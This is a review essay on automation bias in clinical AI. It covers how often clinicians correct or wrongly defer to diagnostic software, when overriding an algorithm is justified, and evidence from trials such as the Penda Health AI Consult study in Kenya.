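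Physicians can also defer too much to human experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of the field, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of judging advice under uncertainty.

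### The correction rate

The correction rate, c, is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that the clinician puts right. If software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and c is 0.4, the clinician fixes 40 errors and 60 go through. In general, the share of cases with an uncorrected software error is

e × (1 − c),

where e is the software's error rate. Halving e from 10% to 5% therefore protects as many patients as raising c from 0.4 to 0.7, since either change cuts the uncorrected errors from 6% of cases to 3%. (The formula leaves out the right outputs that clinicians wrongly change, which matter to the question of when to override.)

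To measure the correction rate, c, researchers choose cases with known answers and prepare an output for each, making some outputs wrong on purpose. Clinicians then decide each case with the output in front of them, and c is the share of planted errors they correct. Planting errors is useful because in live care nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. A hospital may record that its doctors changed 5% of the software's diagnoses, but it cannot tell from this figure how many errors they caught.

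Clinicians can also reject a wrong output without correcting it. If a patient has a clot in the lung, the software suggests pneumonia and the doctor writes heart failure, the diagnosis is still wrong. Many studies instead count how often the clinician's answer matches the wrong advice, which is easier to measure. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with residents, scores a response as automation bias if it matches the incorrect suggestion, even though the resident might have given the same wrong answer alone.

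A good experiment therefore also measures how clinicians do on the same cases unaided. If they get 70% right alone and 40% right when shown a wrong output, c is 0.4 and the software has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. If they get only 40% right alone, c is still 0.4, but the cases were hard and the software didn't lower their accuracy.

### Radiologists with wrong prompts and missing ones

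The best-known experiment appeared in *Radiology* in 2023. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of breast cancer. The suggestions came from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI product. As Sánchez explains, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

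A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested AI false alarms on brain scans. Nine readers each read 20 scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (artery bulges that can burst). When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the correct reading was "unremarkable".

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion, then wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI, then false AI finding |
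|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 63.3%, then 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 60.0%, then 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, then 45.5% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but only the aneurysm experts were unaffected. With 30 readings per group, that result could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that senior readers are immune. In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

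The drop in the mammography figures overstates the harm of bad advice, because the higher percentages are for cases with correct suggestions, not for unaided readings. The drop therefore also includes the loss of good advice. This does not affect the correction rates (about 0.2, 0.25 and 0.46), but it leaves open how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 comes closer to answering that for errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms twice, once with AI prompts and once without, while a camera tracked their eyes. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the set included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without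 the AI and 39% with it.

That 39% is the rate at which readers corrected the AI's missed cancers, and the 71% is the unaided comparison that the 2023 experiment lacked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports eye-tracking data showing that readers fixated less often and for less time on cases where the AI had missed a cancer. This suggests that they searched less, rather than seeing the cancer and then dismissing it. The size of the drop is uncertain, however, because the study had only ten readers and 14 cancers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with errors.

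### Physicians with an LLM's diagnosis

A radiologist can at least look again at the region the software has marked, but checking an LLM's written diagnosis can take much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this may be why physicians have gained less from LLMs than from image software. The mammography results are a reason to be cautious about this hypothesis, since those readers could check the image and often failed to.

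Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 and first posted as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations, and planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other half.

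Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from, scoring the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The participating physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

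These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the physicians in the second group matched the other group's 90.5% on the three clean cases, they must have diagnosed about 62% of the cases with planted errors correctly to average roughly 76% overall. That would be a much higher correction rate than the radiologists achieved. The estimate is rough, though, and may overstate how well the physicians caught errors, because consulting the model was optional and some of them may never have read the wrong advice. The trial also had no group without an LLM, so it does not show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none.

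### Errors that nobody planted

The errors that software makes in use may be harder or easier to spot than those a researcher invents, so Rosbach and colleagues used a working image model. It was accurate on about half of their samples and made substantial errors on the rest. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate on the screen. Each time, a 10-second countdown ran during half of the images.

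The estimate matters because genetic tests need enough tumour cells in a sample to work. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold, used for one kind of DNA sequencing, as the true value. In 38 of 560 assisted readings (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the right side after seeing a correct one. The software made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, but more of the switches towards its answer introduced an error than corrected one.

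The 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite. It is a share of all assisted readings, including those where the software was right, so it does not imply that the experts corrected 93% of the errors. The share of readings where experts switched to a wrong answer must be higher among those where they started out right and the software was wrong. The 7% may also overstate the software's influence, because no group repeated the task without it. An expert who judges a borderline sample to be 26% one week might well say 24% two weeks later, so some of the 38 reversals could be ordinary inconsistency.

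Reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in each condition, but they were worse under time pressure. The harmful estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, and the experts gave the software's number more weight when they were hurried. With so few reversals, the difference in the size of the errors is suggestive at best. A countdown on a screen is also a poor substitute for the pressure of a long list of waiting samples.

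*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates the software's influence from the difficulty of the case. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with an LLM that played a patient. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it ran out of the physician's sight, and the researchers recorded what it would have displayed.

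When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The comparison suggests that automation bias did not cause most of the 29 matches, and that physicians would have made those mistakes by themselves because the cases that misled the software also misled them. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 37, so the trial is compatible with no automation bias and with a great deal of it.

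The same physicians did better overall with the assistant. They included the correct diagnosis among up to three answers in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. Two details probably favor the software. The physicians could not look anything up in either condition, although they would in a real clinic, and the paper's author affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. In an exploratory analysis, the assistant helped most on the hardest cases and seemed to make performance slightly worse on the easiest, where the physicians hardly needed help.

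The main evidence against widespread copying comes from real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomized 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took a history and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read just before the visit. The researchers then trained a classifier on a sample of the doctors' notes to tell which doctors had seen a report, but it did little better than guessing. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes also did not differ significantly between the groups.

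Tao and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence that they did not transcribe it, but the trial made copying difficult. The report appeared on the patient's phone so that doctors could not paste from it, and they spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. A classifier would find little trace of a wrong diagnosis that a doctor adopted and wrote in her own words, especially if this happened in only a few visits out of a hundred. The doctors did not ignore the reports, since 63 of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for their decisions named its diagnostic suggestions as a valued feature. The trial cannot show how often doctors corrected the chatbot's errors, because nobody planted errors or identified the ones it made.

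### Training, a first opinion and confidence cues

Hospitals usually respond to automation bias with training. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it, and wrong advice still misled them. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. The result does rule out relying on a course as the only safeguard. General knowledge about LLM errors also seems unlikely to be enough, because a physician who knows that the model is sometimes wrong still has to work out whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

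A more specific remedy is for clinicians to form their own view before they see the software's. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the output, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, tested the order with 70 clinicians. Some gave their assessment first and others saw the AI's first. In both versions, the AI then wrote a summary of where the two opinions agreed and differed.

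Clinicians scored an average of 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% with ordinary reference sources and no AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. This gives little support to the idea that forming a first opinion is enough to protect clinicians, but it does not test the idea directly, because Everett and colleagues measured overall performance rather than the correction of errors. The harm from seeing the software's answer first should appear in cases where that answer is wrong, and an accurate model produces few of them. A decisive experiment would both vary the order and plant errors.

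A clinician who must work up every case before seeing the software's answer saves little time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time. A department might reasonably ask clinicians to form their own opinion first only in cases where a wrong answer would be most dangerous.

Confidence cues have the best direct evidence so far. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. The design resembled their earlier trial's, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six written cases, and planted errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but this time every physician received the errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations, and a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating for each case. The rating was the mean from three LLMs of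 different families. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

So the gain is probably real, but it could be tiny or large. Because the physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, it is unclear which of them worked. The benchmark figure alone could be counterproductive if physicians check less carefully after seeing a high number. The traffic light seems more useful because it directs attention to particular cases.

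A more serious doubt is whether the traffic light would work as well on errors that nobody planted. Asking three other LLMs is a sensible way of detecting a mistake that a researcher has written into one model's answer. When a model makes a mistake by itself, perhaps because the case is misleading, other models may make the same one and give it a green light. The Madrid physicians shared many of their assistant's mistakes, and there is no obvious reason why a second LLM would share fewer. A false green light could then make the physician more confident in a wrong diagnosis. (Explanations of the output are a separate proposal, with problems of their own.)

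None of this helps much with errors of omission. A traffic light appears next to a recommendation, so it doesn't help a reader who misses a cancer because the AI marked nothing. *Automation bias in action* in the *Breast Cancer Research* supplement, a conference abstract on mammogram reading, recommends taking these errors into account when setting the software's thresholds. A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but the extra marks take time. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the eye-tracking study spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

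### From planted errors to practice

Studies with planted errors are a good test of whether wrong advice changes clinicians' decisions. The researchers know the right answer, and when they assign the errors at random, a difference between the groups is hard to explain any other way. These studies can also compare two designs under the same conditions, as the traffic-light trial did. However, a hospital cannot simply copy their correction rates into a risk assessment.

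One reason is that errors are far too common in these experiments. They made up 30% of the suggestions in the second part of the 2023 mammography test and half of the altered recommendations in Pakistan. Participants who notice a few absurd answers may start checking everything, in which case the experiment would overstate how well clinicians catch rare errors after months of reliable output. But participants know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, which could make the experiment understate how well they do at work. It is not clear which effect is larger.

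Written cases also remove most of the ways doctors discover mistakes. In a clinic, the physician can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague or see what happens overnight. A wrong diagnosis of pneumonia may become obvious when the antibiotics fail. A written case allows only one decision, based on a fixed set of facts. This is fairly realistic for a radiologist reading screening mammograms, who seldom sees the patient and may have no further information until the next screening round. It is much less realistic for a family physician. Despite their small size, the mammography experiments are therefore probably better evidence about ordinary practice than the LLM trials.

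Care can improve overall even when the software severely biases readers. Suppose that a screening programme sees 1,000 women with cancer, and that the software misses 100 of the cancers. If readers would find 71 of those 100 without the software but only 39 with it, as the eye-tracking figures imply, they miss 32 more cancers because of the software. The programme still finds more cancers in total if the software's marks raise detection among the other 900 by more than about 3.6 percentage points.

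Something like that seems to have happened in MASAI, the large Swedish screening trial. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard reading by two people, with the same specificity. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). Errors that nobody caught would eventually show up among these cancers, but their total does not measure how well the readers corrected the software. To measure that, a screening programme would have to check the software's original output and count all the cancers it missed, including those a reader found at the time.

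## When a clinician should override the algorithm

A clinician overrides an algorithm by departing from its output. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions on mammograms overrode too rarely, but clinicians can also override too often. The false-override rate, w, is the share of the algorithm's right outputs that the clinician replaces with a wrong decision. If the algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and w is 0.03, clinicians turn 27 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Because right outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, even a low w can add enough errors to offset many of the clinicians' corrections.

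### Permission to override

Guidelines on medical AI almost always let the clinician override the system. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association want much the same. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that such texts leave open when overriding is appropriate. One consensus guideline, for example, calls for overruling predictions "when necessary", which permits the clinician to override but leaves her to work out when she has good reason to.

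Some people treat the clinician's permission to override an algorithm as a general rule in the clinician's favor. In a 2022 survey, *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's judgment should prevail. The question gave no details of the case, so the students were choosing based on who had made the judgment.

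Overriding an algorithm can be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues mention the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerized safety system. They used an example from outside medicine because researchers have hardly studied patients harmed by a wrongful override. The lack of medical examples does not show that such harm is rare, since a hospital that investigates a missed diagnosis may never check whether software had flagged it.

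### Disagreement between equals

Many philosophers hold that when two equally capable people judge the same evidence and disagree, each should give the other's view as much weight as her own. Neither can favor an opinion just because it is hers, since the other could do the same. So if a diagnostic algorithm is as reliable as the clinician, neither verdict should automatically prevail.

If the algorithm is more reliable, the same reasoning seems to favor deferring to it. Pozzi and colleagues discuss two versions of this view. Bjerring and Busch think that a physician's duty to form accurate beliefs requires her to follow a superior system, although they worry about what this would do to patient-centered care. Grote and Berens find it reasonable for a dermatologist to defer to an algorithm when the two disagree about a skin lesion but are similarly confident, because developers probably trained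 the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that gives the clinician and the algorithm equal weight by adding their probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the totals. If the clinician puts the chance of a lung clot at 20% and the algorithm puts it at 60%, the combined figure is 40%. General practitioners (GPs) seem to do something similar without being told to. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave GPs descriptions of hypothetical patients and estimates from a validated cancer risk calculator. On average, the GPs weighed the calculator's estimate and their own equally, and the calculator's influence did not fall much when the two conflicted.

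Averaging is crude, though, because it ignores how common the disease is and whether the clinician and the algorithm tend to make the same mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have the disease. The algorithm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The clinician, judging the case before she sees the algorithm's output, has 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The algorithm flags the patient, but the clinician thinks the patient is healthy.

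Of 1,000 such patients, 100 are sick and 900 are healthy. The algorithm flags 90 of the sick patients, and if its errors are independent of the clinician's, she clears 20% of those, or 18. It also flags 90 of the healthy patients, and she clears 85% of those, or 76.5. The disagreement therefore arises in 94.5 patients, of whom 18 are sick, so the probability of disease is 19%. The same calculation in odds is

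(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.2 ÷ 0.85) = 0.235, which corresponds to a probability of 19%.

The algorithm's flag alone would put the probability of disease at 50%, and the clinician's negative judgment alone would put it at 2.5%. Averaging the two gives 26%, which is too high. Although the algorithm is better than the clinician on both measures, she is right in 81% of the cases where it flags the disease and she disagrees, because the disease is uncommon. The algorithm's better overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify deferring to it in a particular case.

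However, clinicians and algorithms often make the same errors. A faint tumour is hard for either a radiologist or a program to detect, and both can mistake an old scar for a tumour. Suppose the clinician and the algorithm miss the same 6 of the 100 sick patients, instead of the 2 expected if their errors were independent, and wrongly flag the same 54 of the 900 healthy ones, instead of 13.5.

| Algorithm's output and clinician's judgment | Independent errors: sick, healthy, chance of disease | Shared errors: sick, healthy, chance of disease |
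|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 72, 13.5, 84% | 76, 54, 58% |
| Algorithm positive, clinician negative | 18, 76.5, 19% | 14, 36, 28% |
| Algorithm negative, clinician positive | 8, 121.5, 6% | 4, 81, 5% |
| Both negative | 2, 688.5, 0.3% | 6, 729, 0.8% |

When the clinician and the algorithm tend to make the same errors, their agreement is much less reassuring. If both are positive, the chance of disease falls from 84% to 58%. If only the algorithm is positive, the chance rises from 19% to 28%, because the clinician would now make most of the algorithm's false alarms too, so a flag she rejects is less likely to be false. If they shared only their misses, that chance would instead fall to 15%. A hospital can't calculate these chances from separate accuracy figures. It has to record both judgments on the same patients, with the clinician's made first.

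Clinicians seem to handle this overlap badly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also ignored how far the AI's information overlapped with their own. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that extra information never makes a perfectly rational person's decisions worse, but someone who treats overlapping judgments as independent can decide worse than she would have alone. In the example, she would take agreement to mean 84% when the correct figure is only 58%.

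It is uncertain how much clinicians' errors overlap with an algorithm's in practice. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts clinicians' errors, which are idiosyncratic, with an algorithm's, which affect whole groups of patients wherever the same model is used. This suggests limited overlap, but the family physicians in Madrid made many of the same mistakes as an assistant whose suggestions they could not see.

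### The threshold for acting

A 19% chance of disease may or may not justify acting on the algorithm's flag. If B is the benefit of acting when the patient is sick, and H is the harm of acting when the patient is healthy, then acting is the better choice when the probability of disease is above

H ÷ (H + B).

Suppose a treatment does a quarter as much harm to a healthy patient as it does good to a sick one. The clinician should then treat only if the probability of disease is above 20%. She should therefore override the algorithm's flag at 19%, which is just below the threshold, but treat at 28%, the figure with shared errors.

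Thresholds for tests are usually far lower. In England, official guidelines recommend urgent investigation for many suspected cancers once the risk reaches about 3%. A GP facing this disagreement over a possible cancer should refer the patient, even though the algorithm's flag is probably a false alarm. So even a clinician who correctly believes the software is wrong does not always have a reason to override it.

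Knowing a patient's cancer risk doesn't settle the referral decision for every GP. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, an algorithm's estimate modestly increased the share of appropriate referral decisions, from 63% to 68%, with "uncertain" answers counted as inappropriate.

### Asking a second physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that diagnostic software cannot be a clinician's peer, however accurate it is. Two physicians who disagree can give each other reasons, and one may persuade the other. A physician cannot argue with software in this way. She has to justify her decision against a verdict she can neither confirm nor rebut, and she remains responsible for the result.

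Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", which requires a second physician's opinion only when the software's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's initial one. Hospitals would save the time that second physicians now spend confirming diagnoses, and people would still settle the disputes. The rule depends on the first physician committing to a diagnosis before seeing the software's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post about their paper, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that she might instead look at the software's diagnosis and work backwards to a matching one of her own.

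In the worked example, the clinician and the algorithm disagree on 224 of the 1,000 patients if their errors are independent, and on 135 if they share errors as in the table. A second physician has to find time to review each of these cases.

The value of the second opinion depends on the threshold for acting. Suppose the second physician is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. If she also thinks the patient is healthy, the probability of disease drops from 19% to 5%. If she thinks the patient is sick, it rises to 56%. With a treatment threshold of 20%, her opinion determines whether the patient is treated. With a referral threshold of 3%, the patient should be referred whatever she thinks, so asking her only causes delay. A second opinion is worth seeking only when it could change what happens to the patient, so Kempt and Nagel's rule is too broad.

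Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that the rule is too narrow because agreement also needs justifying. A physician and a program may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. They conclude that if disagreement calls for a second physician, so does agreement, and then the software saves no time. They take this as a reason to reject the rule.

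The table supports their premise but not the symmetry they infer from it. With shared errors, two positive judgments leave a 42% chance that the patient is healthy, which would justify another look before a risky treatment. After two negative judgments, a second physician would have to review 735 patients to find the six who are sick. That may be worth doing for a disease that kills within hours, but rarely otherwise.

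Pozzi and colleagues add that waiting for a second physician can harm a patient who needs treatment now, and that the second physician may suggest a third option. The delay is a serious problem in emergencies. The possibility of a third option seems a weaker objection, because the first physician would learn from it that the case is harder than she thought.

### Reasons that justify an override

Pozzi and colleagues base their argument on an imagined patient, a 75-year-old with a small clot in an outer branch of the lung's arteries. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. Software recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician agrees with the software about the diagnosis but would rather monitor the patient closely, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears another bleed.

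Four kinds of reason can justify departing from an output:

- The software lacked relevant facts. A program that reads the CT scan has no information about how ill the patient looks, or about a symptom the patient mentioned only in the consulting room.
- The patient is unlike the people in its training data. If developers trained and tested the software on adults, its 90% sensitivity may not apply to a child.
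- The input was faulty. The patient may have moved during the scan, or a nurse may have entered a weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms. The best response is usually to correct the input and run the software again.
- The patient has other priorities. Someone who fears a bleed more than a small clot may reasonably decline a treatment that most people would accept.

The first three reasons to override make the output weaker evidence about the patient. The patient's priorities change only the threshold for acting on the finding, so the physician in the example should still record the clot, tell the patient about it and watch for signs that it is growing. She might also settle on a short course of blood thinners as a compromise between her first plan and the software's. Pozzi and colleagues think such compromises are one of the main benefits of disagreement, and they advise against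 any standard procedure for resolving it. They are right that no single rule fits every disagreement, but a hospital can still set thresholds for common decisions.

Pozzi and colleagues consider an experienced doctor's gut feeling valuable knowledge, whereas Bjerring and Busch treat it more as an excuse for not following a better system. The clinician's 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity help resolve this disagreement because they already reflect her intuition. Her negative judgment therefore deserves only the weight these figures give it. To give it more weight, she needs a reason that the figures do not reflect, such as a blurred scan.

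A clinician should also ask whether her reason for overriding the software would have counted if the software had agreed with her. If she notices blur only on scans where she dislikes the result, she is using it as an excuse to reject the result. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for health care facilities, calls this tendency confirmation bias and recommends that hospitals design oversight to reduce it.

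### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

The most informative evidence on how clinicians respond to advice in real care comes from Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes at each stage of a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem and a yellow alert for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. For a serious concern, it shows a red pop-up that she must acknowledge, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

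*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the main trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care.

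The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

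The AI group had a slightly higher raw rate of treatment failure but a lower adjusted figure, possibly because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading given the higher raw rate.

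Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Better decisions change little for patients whose conditions clear up without much treatment, and another researcher, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that primary care has many such patients.

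Six Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the assistant, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. However, they could judge only what the officers had written, and software that prompts people to write fuller notes may improve the notes more than the care. Antibiotic and antimalarial prescribing showed no clear improvement. The reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the assistant. It cost about four US cents per patient.

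The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of alerts, and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

The 71.6% is the share of all 1,000 responses that were unjustified, not the share of overrides. The officers rejected the advice outright only 232 times, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed it partly or fully. Most of these probably involved partial compliance, as when an officer orders the recommended test but still prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic.

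The figures also give a rough minimum for how often the officers rejected sound advice. Even if they rejected all 82 pieces of advice that the panel did not rate as sound, they must also have rejected 150 of the 918 that it rated as sound, or 16%. This isn't the false-override rate, since an officer can reject good advice and still treat the patient well. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians always defer to software.

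The panel may have been too strict. Its members saw the software's advice, which could have influenced them, and they never met the patients. If an officer skipped a test because the patient couldn't afford it and didn't record why, the decision would look unjustified. Sound advice can also be unhelpful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public that the assistant's recommendations are helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. In one helpful case, she thought a baby had a cold, but a yellow alert about his raised heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and she heard the sign of a congenital defect.

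An earlier study at Penda provides a partial check, because its reviewers did not know the software existed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the assistant. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI employees helped write it.

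These physicians found a significant diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the assistant's final verdict on the diagnosis was still red, compared with 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. An unresolved red alert was therefore a warning sign, but more than half of the diagnoses left in red had no significant error. These percentages are approximate because the physicians' agreement with one another was only fair.

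### Alert fatigue

A clinician overrides an alert only if she considers and rejects it, but the record can look the same if she never read it. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved in two groups of clinicians, one of which couldn't see the alerts. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference.

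Part of the problem was that the software often responded too slowly to be useful. Penda sped it up, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with those of their peers. The rate then fell to 20% in the group with the assistant and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

The earlier failures may have had serious consequences. During the first weeks, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the assistant produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they did not yet appear reliably.

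Alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after too many needless ones, is an old problem in hospital software. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety warnings and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides were probably correct. A clinician who ignored every Epic sepsis alert at Michigan would likewise have been right 88% of the time. But if she dismisses alerts out of habit, without looking for a reason to, she will also dismiss the 12% that are correct.

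Penda found that clinicians began to ignore alerts when the assistant raised them too readily. Early versions showed a red alert whenever part of a patient's history was missing. This standard was defensible, but the clinics would have had to change their record-keeping drastically to meet it, so Penda relaxed it. Penda also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another. Even after these changes, some clinicians complained of alert fatigue and of advice that kept changing during a visit. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it, although the later trial recorded 11 minutes in both groups.

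A hospital's average override rate can hide large differences between clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how often radiologists disagreed with software that detects lung clots. Among those who disagreed most, the disagreement rate fell at first and later rose, perhaps because they deferred too much and then regained their independence. Some clinicians also distrust algorithms in general. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on this "algorithm aversion" have found it. This is relevant to the dispute over whether overrides make care less accurate overall.

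### What makes an override free

In the thyroid case described by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the endocrinologist thinks the nodule is harmless, but overriding the software would mean more work and legal risk for her than complying. This can distort her action threshold, the risk of cancer above which she orders a biopsy. Suppose a biopsy is in the patient's interest only if the risk is above 5%, and she puts it at 2%. The patient is better off without a biopsy, but the extra work and legal risk might lower her threshold to 1%, so she orders one even though she still thinks the nodule is harmless. Hardly anyone will question a needless biopsy that software recommended, but if she overrides the software and misses a cancer, there will be a written record of her override. She is free in practice to override the software when these pressures don't move her threshold away from the level that is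 best for the patient.

Requiring the same paperwork for accepting and rejecting the algorithm's advice would help. *The EU AI Act* recommends structured override protocols and staff with the authority and technical means to adapt or switch off a system. For serious alerts, such a protocol could require a one-line reason for either decision, with the four reasons above as ready-made options for rejecting the advice.

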